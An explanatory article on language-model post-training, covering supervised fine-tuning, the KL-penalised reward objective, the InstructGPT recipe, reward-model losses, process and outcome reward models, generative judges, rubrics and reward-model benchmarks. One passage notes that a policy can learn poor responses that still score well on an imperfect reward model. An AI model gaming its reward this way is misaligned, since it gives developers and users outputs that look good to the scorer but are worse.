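# Reward-Model Training and Rejection Sampling in the Post-Training of Language Models

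## What is post-training, and which methods does it consist of?

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and it turns a language model into a useful assistant. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It produces whole passages by picking a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. In pretraining, developers fit the network to web pages, books and code, often 5 to 50 trillion tokens according to *Lecture 1* of Nathan Lambert's course on post-training. Post-training covers showing the model good answers, gathering judgements about which of its own answers are better, and adjusting the network to make better answers more probable.

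Two techniques recur in post-training recipes. In reward-model training, developers fit a second model to predict how people will judge a response. In rejection sampling, they generate many responses and keep only the best. Both techniques arose from the same problem, which is easiest to see in a model without post-training.

### What a pretrained model does with a question

A pretrained model, or base model, continues text. Given a request, it produces whatever might plausibly come next in a document, which may well be another request. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) reprints an example from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a good continuation, because both sentences could appear in a list of school exercises, but it doesn't explain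 the moon landing as an assistant would. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is very different from doing the task a user wants done.

A base model often contains the relevant knowledge before post-training. In an example from Lambert, Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B is given the opening words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, outputs Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

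Examples like this one led OpenAI to say, in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), that post-training "unlocks" abilities a model already has. OpenAI's post-training at the time used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, which left little room to teach the model anything new. The "unlocking" description is now dated. Developers spend far more compute on every stage of post-training, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues argue in their survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), that some of it can also bring within reach useful behaviour that the model would almost never have produced before.

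### Supervised fine-tuning

The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In SFT, this dataset pairs prompts with good responses written by people or generated by a stronger model.

The data first need a format that marks who is speaking. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert describes the three usual roles: a system message with background instructions, the user's messages, and the assistant's responses. A template turns the conversation into one long sequence of tokens, with special markers at the start and end of each turn. When a user sends a question, the software adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates tokens until it produces an end marker. The post-trained model still works by continuing text, but training on thousands of such conversations has made an answer the likely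 continuation.

The training objective is also the one from pretraining. For a prompt $x$ and a good response $y^\star$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\pi_\theta(\cdot)$ for the probability it gives to the next token of the good response, given the prompt and the response so far. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training changes the weights so as to bring the sum down.

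The sum runs over the response tokens only. Developers usually "mask" the system and user tokens, which means leaving their terms out of the loss. They do this partly because the model has to learn to respond to requests rather than write them. Masking also keeps long prompts from dominating the loss. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, gives the example of a record with 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 response tokens. Without masking, about 95% of the loss terms would come from the prompt, and training would mostly teach the model to reproduce users' requests and template boilerplate. Masking doesn't save computation, because the network must still read the whole prompt as context. In a conversation with several turns, developers either train on every assistant response or mask all but the last.

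SFT takes little compute compared with pretraining, yet it improves the model a lot. Lambert estimates that SFT needs at least 1,000 to 10,000 good examples to be useful in a narrow domain, and that about a million prompts are enough to prepare a general-purpose model for the later methods. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, is ten to a hundred times lower than in pretraining, to prevent overfitting to the narrower data.

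SFT has two weaknesses, and the remaining methods exist largely because of them. First, a person or another model has to be able to produce the good response. Judging responses is easier. Jurafsky and Martin point out that people can say which of two results they prefer with little idea of how to make either. Second, the model learns from text it did not write. During SFT it always predicts the next token after a flawless beginning, but in use it has to continue from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes, and SFT may never have shown it how to recover from those.

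### Policies, preferences and rewards

The methods that come after SFT use terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a score. The language model being trained is called the *policy*, written $\pi$. It is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

A *preference pair* consists of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, the prompt is a question about whether garlic helps with colds. The annotator chose the answer that garlic can help but may make you stink, and rejected the answer that it would probably help because it might be one of the best natural antibiotics.

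A *reward* is a number that measures how good a response is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that, in the standard setup, the reward applies to the response as a whole. An answer of 500 tokens gets one score, which doesn't show which sentences raised or lowered it. The score can come from a reward model, which developers fit to preference pairs. When software can check whether a response is correct, the score can instead come from a *verifier*, such as a unit test for code or a comparison with the known answer to an arithmetic problem.

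Post-training methods also differ in whose responses the policy learns from. *On-policy* data are responses sampled from the current version of the model in training. *Off-policy* data come from any other source, such as human writers, another model, or an earlier version of the same model. Zhao and colleagues treat this distinction as the main division in the field, ahead of the choice of loss function, because it determines which mistakes training can correct. Developers often use both kinds of data, partly because on-policy data contain the model's actual errors and off-policy data can contain good behaviour that the model would not yet produce by itself.

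### The objective: reward, minus a penalty for drifting

With these terms it is possible to state what most preference-based methods are after. They look for the policy that earns a high average reward while staying close to a *reference model*, a frozen copy that is usually the model as SFT left it. In symbols:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

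The first term is the expected reward $r$, taken over prompts $x$ from a dataset $D$ and responses $y$ from the policy. The second is the *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence*, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. The developers choose the number $\beta$, which sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, so without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a policy can end up producing poor responses that still score well. Jurafsky and Martin also warn that a model optimised for reward alone will typically forget what it learned in pretraining, as training pushes it towards high scores on a relatively small set of preference data.

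The KL divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a response and averages it over responses from the policy:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. With natural logarithms, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If training had left the probabilities unchanged, the divergence would be zero.

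If the reference model had instead given A a probability of only 0.01 and training had raised it to 0.41, the shift would still be 40 percentage points, but the divergence would be about 1.22, more than three times as large. The penalty is largest for responses to which the reference model gave a very low probability, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also emphasizes. Real models have too many possible responses to sum over, so developers use sampled responses to estimate the divergence.

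People in the field often call KL divergence "KL distance". Lambert retracted the term in *Q&A 2* after a viewer objected, because a distance is the same in both directions and KL divergence isn't. In the first example, swapping the two distributions changes the value from 0.37 to 0.51.

The same toy case shows what $\beta$ does. Suppose A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0, and the reference model again assigns each a probability of 0.5.

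| Policy's probability of A | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective, β = 0.5 | Objective, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

With the larger penalty, the policy does better if it leaves B some probability, while with the smaller one it does better if it always chooses A. Always choosing A is the desired outcome if the reward is right about A, but leaving B some probability does less damage if the reward is wrong. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that developers who take their rewards from verifiers have settled on different practices for this penalty.

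### The InstructGPT recipe of 2022

OpenAI set the pattern for post-training with *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). The team started from GPT-3 and produced a family of models named InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers and worked in three steps.

The team began with SFT, fine-tuning GPT-3 on good responses that labellers wrote to about 13,000 training prompts. The labellers had also written most of the prompts, and customers had submitted the rest through OpenAI's test interface. After one pass through the data, the model's loss on held-out examples began to get worse, the usual sign of overfitting. The team still trained for 16 passes because human ratings kept improving. This was an early hint that next-token loss doesn't always match the quality people perceive.

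In the second step, the team trained a reward model using 33,000 prompts. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking four responses yields six preference pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so this was an efficient way to collect comparisons. The team then trained a model with 6 billion parameters to give the preferred response in each pair the higher score.

The third step was reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels. The policy generated a response to each prompt, the reward model scored it, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The KL penalty applied at every token, with the SFT model as the reference. The full procedure is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

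The reinforcement-learning step made the model worse at some standard language tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing some of the original pretraining objective back into the updates greatly reduced these declines, and labellers liked the results just as well.

Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. InstructGPT also beat the 175-billion-parameter model trained with SFT alone about 73% of the time, which is a better measure of the value of the second and third steps. OpenAI selected and instructed the labellers, but a separate group who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the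 model had not simply learned the first group's tastes.

Ouyang and colleagues also noted that the second and third steps can be repeated by collecting comparisons on the newest policy, training a new reward model, and then training a new policy. In practice, most of their comparisons came from the SFT models. The reward model was therefore trained mainly on responses that were off-policy once reinforcement learning was under way, and it had to score responses that were growing less like its training data.

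### The methods side by side

Later recipes have more stages but use similar components. *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning as the typical components of a current recipe. DPO trains the policy on preference pairs with a single loss and no separate reward model. *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that DPO also avoids the work of generating new answers during training, which PPO requires.

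Rejection sampling comes in two forms. In best-of-N sampling, the system generates N responses to a user's question and shows the one that scores highest. This isn't strictly training, because the model doesn't change and the extra computation must be repeated for every question. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers generate and score responses beforehand, then run ordinary SFT on the highest-scoring ones to improve the model itself.

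Lambert describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning, PPO and DPO as three ways of pursuing the same underlying objective. This is only loosely true of rejection sampling, because its loss has no KL term. The methods clearly differ in what a team needs before it can start and in how much text the model must generate.

| Method | Data it needs | Samples from the model during training? | Changes the weights? |
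|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with good responses | No | Yes |
| Best-of-N sampling | A reward model or verifier | No training; N samples for every user request | No |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Prompts, plus a reward model or verifier | Yes, in a batch before each round of fine-tuning | Yes |
| Direct preference optimisation | Preference pairs | No, in its standard form | Yes |
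| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, plus a reward model or verifier | Yes, at every step | Yes |

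## How is a reward model trained?

A standard reward model is a language model that outputs a single score instead of text. Training it begins with collecting preference pairs.

### Collecting comparisons

The people who compare responses are usually paid contractors. For InstructGPT, OpenAI recruited labellers through Upwork and Scale AI, screened them with a test and answered their questions in a shared chat room (Ouyang et al.). Most of the prompts came from customers. The team took no more than 200 from any one user and filtered out personal information.

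For Llama 2, Meta's family of open-weight models, annotators wrote the prompts themselves and then chose between two responses from different versions of the model (*Llama 2*, 2023). Meta chose this simple comparison over other schemes mainly to collect a wider variety of prompts. Annotators also rated the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better.

Lambert's *Preference Data* describes two other scales: a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic that forces a choice. Whichever scale they use, developers usually keep only which response won when they train the reward model. The winner may itself be wrong, but less so than the other response.

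Meta gathered 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from about 5,600 comparisons to 249,000. It kept sampling responses from its newest models, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on responses unlike those it has seen. As the models improved, annotators found it harder to choose between responses, and near-ties made up a growing share of the data. Meta also collected separate annotations for helpfulness and safety. Because the two can conflict, it trained a reward model for each.

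Few teams can afford to collect human preference data this way. Lambert estimates that a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 for roughly six weeks of deliveries, and buyers often throw out much of the early data. He writes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released its full human preference data along with its collection methods. Many new teams therefore skip human data and use an existing reward model or an AI judge.

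An AI judge is a language model prompted with the user's question, two responses and a request for a verdict. The judge writes an explanation, then picks the better response or declares a tie, and developers use that verdict as they would a person's. The proportions of the data behind the latest models that come from people and from AI are not public.

Developers can create some comparisons without a judge. For a mathematics problem, they can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. Lambert also describes a request for a poem about goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g". Developers generate one poem from the full request and another from the request without the "g" rule, then label the first as the preferred response to the full request.

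It is still an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the responses. Lambert credits this question to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Prompt writers may favour answers that agree with them. But having someone else judge makes long conversations impractical to collect, because each turn depends on which response was chosen in the previous one.

### From comparisons to a loss

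People often disagree about which response is better. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A reward model therefore predicts the probability that a judge will prefer one response, using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model, every item has a positive strength $p$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability

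$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. Neural networks naturally output numbers that can be negative, so Lambert replaces each strength with $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the network's score. Write $r_w$ for the score of the winning response and $r_l$ for the score of the losing one. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_w}$ gives

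$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}} = \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as the preferred response's score rises further above the other score.

Training looks for the weights that make the collected labels as probable as possible. If the judgements are independent, the probability of all the labels together is the product of these probabilities, one for each pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into something to minimise. The average over the dataset $D$ is the Bradley–Terry loss:

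$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim D}\big[\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)\big]$$

Suppose the model scores one response 1.2 and another 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a judge will prefer the first with probability σ(1) = 0.731. If the judge does prefer the first, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the judge prefers the second, the gap is 0.2 − 1.2 = −1, the probability is σ(−1) = 0.269 and the loss is −log 0.269 = 1.313.

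| Winner's score | Loser's score | Probability of the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.269 | 1.313 |
| 101.2 | 100.2 | 0.731 | 0.313 |

Training on a pair raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The gradient with respect to each score has a magnitude of one minus the probability that the model assigns to the label. This is 0.269 in the first row and 0.731 in the second, so a pair that the model ranks wrongly changes the weights much more than one it ranks correctly.

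In the third row, adding 100 to both scores leaves the gap between them unchanged, and the loss depends only on that gap. A score of 1.2 is therefore neither good nor bad by itself. Before starting reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that responses written by labellers averaged zero.

The loss also never compares responses to different prompts. A model could add 5 to the score of every response to just one prompt without changing its loss. Using the same weights to score all prompts limits such shifts, and Meta found that Llama 2's reward scores rose fairly steadily with people's quality ratings on a seven-point scale. Even so, *CE-RM* (2026), a paper on generative judges, lists poor calibration and weak generalisation across prompts among the known faults of Bradley–Terry models. Score shifts between prompts do no harm when developers pick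 the best of several responses to one prompt, but they can mislead developers who rank responses to different prompts against each other.

Bradley–Terry also assumes that score gaps add up. If A is 1 point ahead of B, and B is 1 point ahead of C, then A must be 2 points ahead of C and beat it 88% of the time. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit their preferences. Lambert describes Bradley–Terry as a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

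### The network and its training

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides the standard architecture into three parts. The first is the *backbone*, an existing language model that reads the prompt and response and computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at every token. The second part keeps only the last token's hidden state. The third, the *scalar head*, computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in that state. It replaces the layer that would otherwise predict the next token.

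In a backbone such as Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden state at each token has 4,096 numbers, so the head adds about 4,096 weights to a network of 8 billion. Training updates both the head and the backbone. The head computes the score from the last token's hidden state because each hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the last can reflect the whole response.

Developers differ on which model to use as the backbone. OpenAI used a model that had been through SFT, and limited it to 6 billion parameters partly because training with 175 billion could be unstable. Meta started Llama 2's reward models from its chat models so that both would contain the same knowledge. A reward model with less knowledge than the chat model might fail to detect fabricated claims and reward them.

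Training usually lasts one epoch, a single pass through the data. Meta found in early Llama 2 experiments that training for longer could cause overfitting, in which a model memorises its training pairs and does worse on new ones. This is probably because each comparison contains little information. A good response of 300 tokens gives SFT 300 predictions to learn from, whereas a preference label is one choice between two options, which a model with billions of weights can easily memorise.

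A reward model can overfit in a single pass over its training data. This happened when the InstructGPT team first shuffled all its comparison pairs into one dataset, where each response from a labeller's ranking of nine appeared in eight different pairs. The team solved the problem by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. This also took less compute, because the network had to run on each response only once.

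### Margins and full rankings

The basic loss treats a narrow win and a clear one alike. For Llama 2, Meta used the annotators' strength ratings to add a *margin* $m$, which the winner's lead has to cover:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$$

If the annotator called the winner significantly better in the earlier example, with scores of 1.2 and 0.2, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.693, and a margin of 3 raises it to 2.127. Meta tried both margins for such pairs, with smaller margins for weaker preferences, down to zero for near-ties.

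The margins raised average accuracy on Meta's helpfulness test only slightly, from 62.5% with no margin to 63.0% with the small margins and 62.9% with the large ones. The large margins helped most on the clearest pairs, where accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7%, and did not help on near-ties. They also pushed scores towards two extremes, which could cause trouble later because algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution.

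*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because of "diminishing improvements after data scaling". A plausible explanation is that, with enough comparisons, a reward model trained with the ordinary loss learns how much better one response is than another, because annotators agree on clear wins and split on close calls. Meta still used the strength ratings to filter the data, discarding pairs in which the winner was only slightly or marginally better. It also asked annotators to improve some winning responses, which gave the reward model a third, still better response to learn from.

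When annotators rank more than two responses, developers can break the ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did, or use a *K-wise* loss on the ranking as a whole. The usual choice is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of picks. The judge picks the best of all $K$ responses, then the best of those left, and so on:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

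With scores of 1.2, 0.2 and −0.8, the first response ranks first with probability 0.665, and the second then ranks above the third with probability 0.731. The ranking therefore has a probability of 0.486 and a loss of 0.721. With only two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Lambert gives the Starling models as an example of the formula's use.

### Outcome and process reward models

Where answers are either right or wrong, a reward model can learn from single responses. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) predicts whether a solution is correct. Its head produces a probability $p$ at every token of the response, and training compares each of these with one label $z$ for the whole solution, 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The loss at each token is binary cross-entropy:

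$$-\big[z \log p + (1-z)\log(1-p)\big]$$

Suppose a model is asked how many pencils a shop has left after selling five from three boxes of 12. It writes "3 × 12 = 36" and then "36 − 5 = 29". The correct answer is 31, so every token in the solution gets the label 0, including those in the correct first step. If the outcome reward model (ORM) gives one of these tokens a 0.8 probability of leading to a correct answer, its loss on that token is 1.61. The ORM can learn that the multiplication was correct only by training on many solutions, some of which contain the same step and reach the right answer.

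A *process reward model* (PRM) learns from a label for each step of a solution. The first line would be labeled "correct" and the second "incorrect". Steps that neither help nor hurt are labeled "neutral". The head predicts one of these three classes, and the loss counts only the tokens at the ends of steps. The step labels show where a solution went wrong, but a person or an automated method has to check every step.

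Lambert warns that some papers use "outcome reward model" for a Bradley–Terry model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. Such a model gives each response one score at the end. A *pairwise* model instead takes both responses together as input and selects one, which makes it hard to use for rating a single response.

| Model | Input when in use | Training label | Loss | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
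| Bradley–Terry | Prompt and one response | Which of two responses won | −log σ of the score gap | One score |
| Pairwise | Prompt and two responses together | Which response won | Usually cross-entropy on the choice | The preferred response |
| Outcome (ORM) | Prompt and one response | Whether the answer is correct | Binary cross-entropy at every response token | Probability of correctness at each token |
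| Process (PRM) | Prompt and a response in steps | Whether each step is correct | Three-class cross-entropy at the end of each step | A judgement of each step |
| Generative judge | Prompt and one or more responses, often with criteria | Which response won, or a known score | None if only prompted; otherwise SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning | A written critique with a verdict or score |

### Generative judges

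A generative judge writes a critique before it gives a score, so people can read its reasons. It can also use more computation on a hard case. Developers can have it write several different critiques of the same response and add up the scores, whereas a scalar model gives that response the same score every time.

At first, developers prompted a general-purpose model to act as a judge. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that they then began training judges with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO), and more recently with reinforcement learning. Preference data suit reinforcement learning well because a program can check whether the judge picked the response that people preferred.

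In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University trained such a judge. Their model writes its own principles for each case, then a critique, then a score from 1 to 10 for each response. The team first sampled many judgements and fine-tuned the model on those that agreed with the known preferences, leaving out cases that it always got right. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 when the best response got the highest score and −1 when it didn't.

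The team also trained other kinds of reward model on the same base, Gemma-2-27B, with compatible data, which makes the comparison more informative than most. The table gives the average of four benchmark scores and two of the individual scores. One benchmark tests whether the model can pick out verifiably correct answers, and the other, RMB, covers helpfulness and harmlessness in a broad range of situations.

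| Model | Average | Verifiable correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 67.8 | 58.8 | 64.8 |
| Bradley–Terry | 68.6 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| Pairwise | 69.0 | 64.8 | 58.2 |
| Trained generative judge | 69.9 | 59.8 | 69.0 |
| The same, best of 32 judgements combined | 72.8 | 63.2 | 70.3 |

The Bradley–Terry model and the generative judge have similar average scores unless the judge writes 32 critiques for each case and a second model chooses which ones to count. Their scores differ far more on individual benchmarks. Bradley–Terry was best at spotting correct answers and worst on RMB, so the better choice depends on the task. Scoring a response with Bradley–Terry takes one pass through the network, while writing 32 critiques takes thousands of generated tokens, which is a serious computational burden when reinforcement learning needs scores for millions of responses.

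Rewarding only the verdict can also reinforce poor critiques, because a judge that guesses between two responses will be right half the time. *EnGRICH* (2026) addresses this with a second model, first trained on critiques written by people, that checks whether the judge's critique is accurate and covers the relevant evidence. Developers need this checker only during training.

### Rubrics

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good response. Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on questions that have no single checkable answer, such as requests for medical advice. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) place the methods on a range from a fixed set of principles for every prompt, often called a constitution, to rubrics written for each prompt, to rubrics that change as the policy improves. Rubrics that change can keep up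 with new mistakes, but Shan and Shao warn of feedback loops when the policy and its criteria change together.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested rubrics for individual prompts at Scale AI. A strong model read a reference answer to each question and wrote between 7 and 20 criteria, each with a level of importance. A judge then checked the policy's response against each criterion. The reward is the weight of the criteria it met, divided by the total weight:

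$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The team gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. With one criterion of each kind, a response that misses only the optional criterion scores 2.6/2.9, or 0.90, while one that misses only the essential criterion scores 0.66. In a second version, the judge saw the whole rubric but gave a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than adding up fixed weights.

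The team used these rewards to train a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, which grades responses with criteria written by physicians.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
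| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a good reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which probably favours a model trained on them. The largest relative gain over a plain rating was 31% on the full HealthBench, but only 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

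Rubrics can also make a judge worse. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write a rubric for each question and then use it to choose the best response. Its accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 fell from 57.0% to 50.6%. The accuracy of the larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash barely changed, from 68.3% to 68.7%. The most common problems in the small model's failures that the team examined were missing criteria (34%) and criteria that were misdirected or too rigid (24%).

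These results fit those of Gunjal and colleagues. Qwen3-8B wrote its rubrics from the question alone, without a reference answer or the responses, so it had to predict what would separate good responses from bad ones. Liu and colleagues found something similar with GPT-4o. Its judgements did not improve when it wrote its own principles, but they did when the team kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts. A rubric seems to help when it gives the judge information it would otherwise lack.

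Yue and colleagues got better results by writing one set of instructions for a whole domain, such as mathematics or safety. They used 100 labelled cases to generate several procedures for comparing responses, kept those that worked best, and added specific principles. With these instructions in the prompt, Qwen3-8B reached 70.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 86.8%, without any change to their weights. Part of the gain may come from learning how this benchmark labels its cases, since the 100 cases came from the same domains as the test. However, the instructions also transferred to related domains.

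Another option is to train the model that writes the rubrics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), rubrics from a model trained with reinforcement learning gave better rewards for research reports than general rubrics written by people or rubrics written by GPT-5.

Developers often combine rubrics with other rewards. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which also trains models to write research reports, gives the rubric half the weight in its reward, format and citations a fifth each, and the use of search a tenth. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has a program check whatever rubric criteria it can and a judge handle the rest. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining verifiers for closed problems with rubrics for open questions outperformed either type of reward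 alone. Rubrics can add information even where a verifier exists. For example, a unit test shows whether a program works, but not whether its author took a sensible approach. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a rubric-based judge to select training examples for software agents on this basis, and the agents did better on new tasks.

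## How well do reward models predict human judgement?

On ordinary chat prompts, a strong reward model's choice between responses matches a person's about three times out of four. Two people comparing the same responses often agree no more than that, so a reward model's accuracy means little without the human agreement rate for comparison.

### How often people agree

Ouyang and colleagues found 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers and 77% among a separate group who had produced no training data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, also reported agreement of about 73%. Its researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same policy, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, where a person had written one of the two. Agreement reached about 95% when they discussed the comparisons.

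Agreement between annotators varies more in other datasets. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Anthropic had selected the crowdworkers for the quality of their writing, not for how often they agreed with others. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that expert labellers agreed 81% of the time when both picked a winner, but 63% when ties counted as a third option. In *DMoERM* (2024), annotators agreed more often when they were instructed to score aspects such as readability and logic first.

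These agreement rates limit how often a reward model can match a labeller's choice. Suppose two labellers agree 73% of the time. If every pair of responses is equally contentious, about 84% of people favour the more popular response in each pair (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), and a model that always picks that response will match a random labeller 84% of the time. If instead people are unanimous on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, the same model will match only 73% of the time. The actual maximum is somewhere between these two rates.

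*DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with human votes on prompts from a public chatbot arena, leaving out ties. The proprietary model chose the response that people preferred 74% of the time on general prompts and 88% on mathematics, compared with 60% and 71% for the public model. Each domain had only 120 to 376 pairs, so small differences are unreliable. But both models were tested on the same pairs, so noisy labels probably can't explain the 14-point gap on general prompts.

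Accuracy also doesn't show whether the size of a score gap predicts how often people prefer the higher-scoring response. Anthropic's team found that reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated in this respect. When the gap implied that people would prefer a response 73% of the time, they preferred it about that often. But accuracy fell when both responses had high scores, and reinforcement learning moves a policy towards such responses.

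### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Developers test a reward model on pairs of responses that it was not trained on. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the better response the higher score, so random guessing gives 50%.

*RewardBench* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), made this into a public benchmark with 2,985 pairs in four categories. Chat pairs a good response with a bad one, and Chat-Hard pairs a great response with a good one. Safety tests whether a model scores refusals and compliance correctly on risky requests. Reasoning compares correct and incorrect answers in mathematics and code. The overall score is the average of the four category scores.

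Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA reported in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that, by October 2024, the best of more than 140 models scored 94.1% on the benchmark. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores on it as close to saturation.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one correct response and three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, and the team checked that none overlapped with 20 common tests of language models. This matters because a reward model that was trained on a test's questions may look more useful than it is.

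The six domains are factuality, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, following precise instructions (such as "Answer without the letter u") and ties. A ties question, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", has several right answers. A good reward model should score all of them above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the spread among the right ones.

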